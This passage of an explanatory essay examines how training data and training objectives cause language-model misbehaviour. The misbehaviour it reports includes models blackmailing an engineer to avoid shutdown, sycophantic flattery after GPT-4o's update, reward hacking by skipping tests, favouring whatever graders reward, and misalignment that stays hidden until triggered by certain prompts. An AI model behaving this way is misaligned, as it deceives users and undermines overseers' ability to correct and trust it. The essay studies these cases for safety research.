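Paulo and colleagues could not say what makes a training example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence score. Harm ratings from the classifier WildGuard did not explain influence either. When the training data were half good advice and half bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while the influence scores made more mistakes. Yet removing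 the examples with the highest influence scores left slightly less misalignment than removing the ones WildGuard rated most harmful.

The team repeated the fine-tuning on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned, but the rates varied widely between models trained on the same advice. The most influential examples also differed between models, and filtering OLMo 3's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering with its own scores. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it, so inspecting the text alone cannot determine it.

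All of these runs used the same loss function, so they don't show how much a different one would have helped (other researchers have limited emergent misalignment by adding a penalty to the loss). They also don't show why training on bad career advice should affect answers about ruling the world. A common explanation is that the model already has some representation of a malicious character from earlier training, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. If so, the pretraining data is part of the cause.

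### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

Some researchers have tested the effect of pretraining data directly by training moderate-sized models from scratch on different text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by discarding any that contained at least two terms from a long list.

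The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they did no better than chance when they evaluated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they were given all the options together, but multiple-choice tests can reward guesswork. On the original version of this test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

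O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning it after 10,000 training steps. But a safeguard that the team added to an unfiltered model after pretraining quickly stopped working, even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

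Specific facts are the easiest thing to attribute to training data, because a model has few other ways to learn them. But removing the relevant text from the data removed only the stored knowledge. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, models trained on the filtered data could use it about as well as the model trained on all the data. Their general ability to read and reason came from the remaining data and from the architecture and objective, which were the same in every run.

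### Removing and adding stories about AI

Unlike a fact, a tendency to deceive people or resist being shut down could be picked up from many kinds of text. Some researchers suspect that it comes partly from science fiction and safety research in the pretraining data, which describe AI systems doing these things. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining three more models of the same size as their baseline, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model.

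The researchers removed most of the text about AI from the training data of one of these models. For the other two, they kept that text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but the other 1,503 had no matching documents.

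| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most impressive because the improvement carried over to scenarios the added documents did not cover. This shows that pretraining data can strongly influence this kind of choice. The evidence that stories about bad AI cause bad behavior is weaker. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51% may reflect guessing more than a preference for misaligned actions. Adding those stories also made no difference to the other scenarios.

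Removing text about AI lowered the rate, but the filter took out neutral and favorable discussion along with the alarming stories, so the drop can't be attributed to removing the stories alone. Any of the remaining 31% that isn't due to text the filter missed must have another cause.

Later training changed the effect of the same documents. Tice and colleagues put all four models through identical fine-tuning and preference training. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did best. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI had done worse than the baseline before this later training, but afterward it did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

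The timing of the data also mattered. The finished chat model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when the team added the favorable documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, and 13.2% of the time when the team spread about ten times as many throughout. The favorable documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the team trained each version only once and could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

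### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested leading AI models in fictional scenarios where they acted on a company's behalf, with access to tools such as email. Its own Claude 4 models and others sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for Claude's behavior. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or other parts of the training might have had bad side effects. The safety training might also have failed to cover situations like these, so that Claude fell back on expectations about AI from its pretraining text.

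They now think this last explanation is largely correct. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without the email access and other tools in the scenarios. Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had another name, as if it were continuing a story about a different character. Training on fictional stories about admirable AI reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories did not mention blackmail. A larger version of this experiment added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

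The effect depended heavily on what the added data contained. Examples in which an AI refused to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the refusals also included thoughtful ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement.

These experiments show that better data can fix much of the problem, but they are only indirect evidence of what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by pretraining a model without it. Training on new stories could correct a tendency that older stories did not create, just as a special diet can treat phenylketonuria, a genetic disease. Tice and colleagues did remove such text and saw a moderate improvement,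 though in a much smaller model and on simpler tests.

The evidence against the other two explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that a small Claude model's alignment kept improving as they trained it with reinforcement learning, and they took this as evidence that neither their safety training nor the rest of the training was to blame. But they used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, which they had chosen as the most likely to reduce misbehavior. The experiment therefore could not reveal harm from other tasks, such as coding exercises where a model can earn a reward by cheating.

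If the explanation is right, the bad behavior came partly from missing data. Researchers cannot test for that by deleting examples, and influence scores cannot detect it because they only rank examples that exist. Fixing behavior in one set of scenarios also does not guarantee good behavior in others. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic reported more concerning behavior by AI models in new simulated settings.

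### Traits that pass through numbers

In all these cases, someone who read the training data could have found a plausible source for the behavior. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger phenomenon, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the "student", on them. When asked about its favorite animal, the student chose cats more often than before fine-tuning.

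The process that passed on a harmless preference for cats might also pass on a worse trait, and a developer who screened the numbers would find nothing wrong with them. Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model.

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this could happen. Its number score is u + v, its cat score is u, and both parameters start at zero. A developer creates the teacher by raising u to 1, which makes both scores 1. The student also starts with both parameters at zero and learns only to match the teacher's number score. Training raises u and v equally until both are 0.5, so the student has a cat score of 0.5 without seeing any data about cats. If the student's cat score depended on a separate parameter instead, the same training would leave it at zero.

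A similar result holds for larger models that start from the same parameters. Let Δ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J hold the slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs under squared loss, its first small step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. Comparing the direction of this step with Δ gives

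Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the training uses. The argument requires both models to start with the same parameters, because otherwise Δ would not describe the gap between them. It also covers only one small step toward a teacher altered by training. In the cat experiment, the teacher was given an instruction rather than trained, and the student saw only the numbers the teacher wrote, so the calculation does not guarantee that a preference will transfer.

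Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it often does not. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns an addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow matrices, α controls the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a favorite animal. They varied the rank and the system prompt, a short instruction at the start of each conversation that identified the model as either Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves when they were the teacher's favorite animal. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

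| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The rank is a setting of the student's training and doesn't affect the teacher's numbers, yet changing it took the rate in the top row from 1% to 50% and back down to 22%. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the preference did not transfer. The same student could mention wolves in 98% of its answers under one prompt and 1% under another. In some tests with other animals, most of the effect depended on how the fine-tuned model processed the word "Qwen" in its instructions.

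The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent transfer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose the service's method. Nief and colleagues studied only a few open models, and one of them, Llama 3.1, showed no transfer under any setting they tried.

The numbers are still a cause of the preference. Simon Schrodi and colleagues identified the few places in the sequences where the biased teacher's choice differed from what an unbiased model would have written. When they left those places out of the training, the effect disappeared. But by the same test, the starting model, the fine-tuning method and the prompt are causes too. This is hard to explain by the data alone, because nothing in the numbers expresses a love of wolves or cats. The same numbers could change one model's preferences but not another's.

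Subliminal learning is unusual among these cases because researchers kept the data fixed and changed how the model learned from them. The experiments on OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 show that much or all of a habit depended on particular examples, and the pretraining experiments show that removing text can remove knowledge and shift a model's choices. None of these experiments used another objective or architecture with the original data. Paulo and colleagues compared different models and got different rates of misalignment from the same advice, but they always used the same loss function. Anthropic mostly added data, so its results are better evidence of how to fix the behavior than of what caused it. Data were a cause of nearly every behavior in these studies, often a large one, but we can't tell from the studies what percentage of a language model's bad behavior comes from its data.

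## When does the reward or training goal cause the behavior?

To find out how the training objective affects a language model's behavior, researchers need to change the objective while keeping the data the same. Companies rarely publish such tests on their own chatbots, so the evidence in the best-known cases comes from investigations that began after a model had developed a strange behavior.

### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

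After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause.

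ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. A habit learned from the internet in general would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities. The model had instructions to be playful when using the Nerdy personality, which explained part of the pattern but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next.

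OpenAI then examined the reinforcement learning, comparing outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward did not necessarily favor the words themselves. But training makes highly scored outputs more likely, including whatever words they contain.

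The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet during training, mentions of goblins and other creatures also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. This can happen because a model uses the same parameters in both settings. The habit could also spread through data, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. An attribution method might correctly trace GPT-5.5's goblins to these examples and still miss the reward that had made such outputs common.

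GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit did not require the personality's instructions. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the problem, and OpenAI does not say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. The habit could have come from the reward, the reused outputs or both.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant.

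There is good evidence that a reward started the habit of mentioning creatures, but OpenAI has not published a test in which it retrained the model with only the reward removed or only the data filtered. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when the company retired the personality, but that changed the prompts people used and not the model's training. We therefore can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reward and how much came from the data.

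### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious habit, sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began restoring the old version three days later.

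According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combined several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and feedback has 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. If feedback's weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

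OpenAI blamed the buttons only in part. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. If only the combination of changes caused the flattery, testing them one at a time would have found no cause. That would be the reverse of the two-group example, where each of three changes accounted for the whole gap. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy, so a single change might have increased it without anyone noticing.

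The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it confirms that the update caused the flattery but doesn't show which change was responsible. The checks before launch were poorly suited to finding the problem, because they relied partly on user approval, which was also part of the reward. OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

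Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) separates what the preferences contribute to sycophancy from what the optimization adds.

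This training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With ideal optimization, the chance that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y))

Here π_base is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. Agreement then rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If the rewards are swapped, agreement falls to 14% and then 5%. Optimization makes the higher-reward response more likely, but under this formula a model that never agreed with false beliefs would not start doing so.

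Something must cause the reward to favor agreement. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to agree with the user, and people compare each with the same correction. They prefer nine of the agreeing answers 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is appalling, only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth. They average −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction on average.

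Very weak optimization would therefore make agreement slightly less common. But at β = 1, agreement would rise from 30% to about 37%, because training soon eliminates the appalling answer and then mostly promotes the other nine. The same preference data can thus reduce or increase flattery, depending on how strong the optimization is.

Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. They then had a chatbot write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, agreement with the user rose on the questions where the reward favored it and fell on the others.

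Only the amount of selection changed in that test, so optimization was a cause of the extra agreement. But the reward favored correction on most questions, so optimizing against human preferences does not always produce flattery. The experiment did not vary the human comparisons used to train the reward models, so the claim that biased raters produce a biased reward rests mainly on the mathematics.

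Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistake. If they are right, that is a reason to be wary of thumbs-up ratings, which come from people rating answers to their own questions.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the first example, subtracting one point would keep agreement at 30%. This would correct the objective but leave the biased preferences as they are. But it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and training could reinforce answers that benefit from the detector's mistakes.

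### Following five harms through training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tracked several behaviors through each step of preference training. They used four language models with between 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters and a public Anthropic dataset of about 100,000 pairs of answers. They first trained each model to imitate the accepted answers. They then trained two copies of the result, one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the other with DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

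| Behavior | Average change over the whole process | Where most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150% | Imitation |
| Choosing true answers | Down 25% | Imitation |
| Revealing private details | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Failing to recognize wrongdoing | From 57% of cases to 38% (PPO) or 40% (DPO) | Both steps |
| Toxic writing | Little change | Small rise in imitation, small fall afterward |

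The toxicity result bears most directly on the role of the objective. A commercial classifier rated 5.7% of the accepted answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. A model that imitates the accepted answers learns from the toxic ones too, while a model trained on comparisons usually learns to avoid the more toxic answer in each pair. This would explain why toxicity rose slightly in the first step and fell in the second, but the changes were small enough to be noise.

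PPO and DPO gave similar results on most measures, so the choice between them seems to have mattered little. The choice between imitation and comparison mattered more, but these also differ in the data they use, because imitation never uses the rejected answers.

The apparent moral improvement and the increase in stereotypes may have the same cause. In the stereotype test, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with offensive statements, and "yes" counted as bias. In the ethics test, they asked whether an action was immoral, and "yes" was always correct because every action was immoral. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. Li and colleagues suspect that the preference data taught the models to agree with users.

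### Why a language model guesses

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and told to answer only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models would make such confident errors, often called hallucinations, even if their training text contained no mistakes.

Pretraining minimizes log loss, which makes a model learn how likely each outcome is. Suppose that when people in the training text are asked for someone's birthday, they give the correct date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" 10% of the time. If the text never gives a particular person's birthday, the model gets the lowest expected loss by dividing the 90% among all 365 dates. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it states a wrong date about 90% of the time. Always answering "I don't know"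 would avoid every error but give a very high log loss.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. (A calibrated model, for example, is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.) If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The result builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from what has been seen exactly once.

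The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, describes this cause of hallucination as unrelated to architecture or data quality. That is right about quality, but the argument still depends on gaps in the data. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models rarely get it wrong. When a person's birthday is missing from the data, the model lacks the answer, and the objective leads it to produce a plausible date anyway.

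Kalai and colleagues accept that errors also come from false statements in training text and from weak models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out its reasoning first, counts letters reliably.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than declining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit.

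They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, and should decline.

This argument is weakened by the fact that a test taken after training cannot change the model. The test affects behavior only if developers train with similar scoring or use it to decide which model to release. Choosing between finished models can matter a great deal, as it did for worst-group accuracy when Idrissi and colleagues selected among classifiers. But the hallucination paper does not compare the same model trained under two scoring rules, and Vempala, one of its authors, called the work "entirely theoretical"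 in a talk.

Kalai and colleagues cite one relevant measurement. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterward. Something in the later training therefore damaged its calibration, but the comparison does not show that all-or-nothing grading was responsible.

Human preferences are another possible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model scores a plausible invention higher than an admission of ignorance. If so, changing how public tests are scored would not fix the part of the problem that comes from the preference data.

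*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses a more pessimistic explanation, which relies on a proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can still decline to answer. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be of limited use as a chatbot.

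### What released models show about guessing

The research firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 50%.

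Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A developer can therefore greatly reduce guessing without adding much knowledge to the model.

The drop would make sense if OpenAI had started penalizing wrong answers in training. But the two models may also differ in their data, size, architecture and how much computation they use for each answer, any of which could affect the rate. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training the same model twice on the same questions, penalizing wrong answers in only one run.

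A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is good, either, because a model can get one by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. On one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### A penalty that limits emergent misalignment

Researchers have run a properly controlled test on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. They then repeated the training on the same examples with a KL penalty added to the loss:

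ordinary loss + λ × D_KL(θ, θ₀)

The penalty grows as the new model θ's next-word probabilities move away from those of the original model θ₀. The constant λ, here 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers to general questions | With KL penalty | Misaligned answers on the training subject | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
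| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

With the same examples and starting model, adding the penalty eliminated more than 90% of the general misalignment in all four cases. By the test of changing one thing at a time, training without the penalty was a cause of the misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues' results show that the loss function can drastically change a model's behavior, although they write that training data ultimately determines it.

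Some of the improvement came from the models learning less, because the penalty discourages any large change, good or bad. The penalized models also gave fewer bad answers on the subject they had trained on, though the drop was smaller. When the team tried to teach the model arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while the penalized model scored 1% or less. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences between the datasets mean little.

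Changing the data worked just as well. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% more examples, chosen from harmless conversations that misaligned models predicted poorly, and general misalignment fell by an average of 94%. The model still learned the narrow bad behavior about as well as before. As in the two-group example, one remedy's success does not rule out the other component as a cause.

Kaczér and colleagues cite a possible reason why the ordinary loss favors broad misbehavior. Soligo and other researchers found that becoming bad in general takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming bad in only one subject, and that the result is more stable. Soligo's team also suppressed the broad misbehavior with a KL penalty, but it returned after a little more training without the penalty. Training on the bad examples evidently still favored broad misbehavior once the penalty was removed.

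Other changes to training help much less. Kaczér and colleagues tried a different penalty that keeps the model's internal representations close to the original ones, and it had almost no effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested 29 learning rate schedules for training on one narrow dataset. None improved the model's general behavior without making it fit the examples less well.

Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect was due to differences in answer length. The rapid improvement disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths.

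### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. A coding model might do this by making the program skip the tests it would fail. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to code. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

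This method, called inoculation prompting, changes the instructions around the tasks but keeps the tasks and the reward the same. The wider harm therefore depended on more than the reward. One plausible explanation is that cheating strengthens the model's representation of a malicious character only when it goes against the user's wishes.

Training a model on bad examples with prompts that make the behavior seem acceptable may hide some misbehavior instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models this way in *Conditional misalignment*. The models did well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompts. Even a harmless instruction, or one with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehavior if its form was similar. The problem was smaller but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included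 reasoning, which makes the setup more like reinforcement learning.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in a data-based remedy. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as code, the rate rose to 22.3%. They did not test the KL penalty, so some of its success might also depend on the choice of questions.

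Cheating can be a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), argues that training on shortcuts can also teach a model a more general strategy of satisfying whoever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, the user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 when a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

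To measure the tendency, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that graders rewarded one style of code and that another group, such as users, preferred a different style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the model used a style when graders favored it than when the other group did.

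They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The later copies followed the grader more strongly. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero throughout the run. Reinforcement learning had therefore increased the model's sensitivity to graders in particular. But they had no parallel run with different rewards, so they couldn't identify which rewards or tasks were responsible.

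The later copies also broke promises more readily when the documents indicated that graders rewarded finishing a task no matter what. This limits what a better reward can achieve. If a model is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty, correcting the reward may improve its behavior in training and tests without making it honest where it expects no grading.

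## Who should answer for the behavior, and where should it be fixed?

OpenAI dealt with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins by retiring a personality, removing a reward and filtering the training data. It did not need to know how much each had contributed to the habit. Deciding who should answer for a behavior is harder, because people can cause harm without being at fault and can be answerable for harm they did not cause.

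### Blame, accountability and liability

The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition to explain why it makes no sense to blame a computer. Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, had compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting in 1996. The bullet played a part in the death, but it did not intend anything. A dataset or a loss function can't be at fault either, so evidence that one of them caused a behavior matters for blame only if it leads to the people who collected the data, chose the loss or neglected to test the result.

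Accountability is broader than blame. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A chief executive may have to answer for a model she had no part in training.

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies Bovens's definition of accountability to public bodies, where an algorithm usually advises an official who makes the final decision. The public body has to account for both the algorithm's output and what the official did with it. If a police force sends patrols to a neighborhood that an algorithm marked as high-risk, the training data explains only part of the decision.

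Liability is a legal duty to compensate a victim. It often follows blame, but under strict liability a company has to pay even if nobody shows that it was careless.

### How blame gets lost

Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" as one obstacle to accountability. The preference data for OLMo 2, for instance, depended on Ai2, OpenAI (whose model graded the answers), and whoever built the 20 models that wrote them. Cooper and colleagues point out that pretrained models make the problem worse, because each one is already the work of many people. They still think engineers can trace harm through such a chain, and they recommend audits at every stage of development.

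Companies can also decide in advance who will answer for what. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which are suited to many different tasks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that the code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This helps settle who answers for a risk inside a company, but not how to divide responsibility between companies.

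Developers can also dismiss harmful errors as unavoidable bugs. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that achieves its promised 94% accuracy. Its developer can write off every missed cancer as part of the expected 6%, but an error rate doesn't determine whose cancers the system misses. In the experiments, changing the loss function or network width changed how errors were distributed across groups, sometimes with little change in average accuracy, so a developer who chose those settings can't treat the distribution as bad luck.

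Developers can also use mathematics as an excuse. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded to the charge of racial bias by pointing out that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. That is true, but somebody still had to choose which definition the tool should satisfy. Developers can blame chance in a similar way. Changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably alter how well a network detects tumors, but the developer decides how many versions to train and which one to release.

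Hooker worried that "biased data" would become another excuse of this kind. Cooper and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers could have dismissed biased data as unavoidable, but many instead developed training methods that cope with it. Those researchers blamed the data and still expected more of model designers.

### Who caused it, who could have known and who could have prevented it?

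Suppose a hospital downloads a free language model and rounds its weights to 3 bits so it will run on the hospital's own computers. The hospital uses the model to rank emergency patients by urgency. The rounded model underrates women's chest pain, though the full-precision model did not. The rounding caused the error, but so did medical texts that describe heart attacks mainly in men, and training that left the model with only a slight preference for the right answer.

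If everyone who caused the harm is responsible, then the people who wrote the texts, the developer and the hospital all are. This standard is too broad to be much use on its own, since almost any behavior has many causes.

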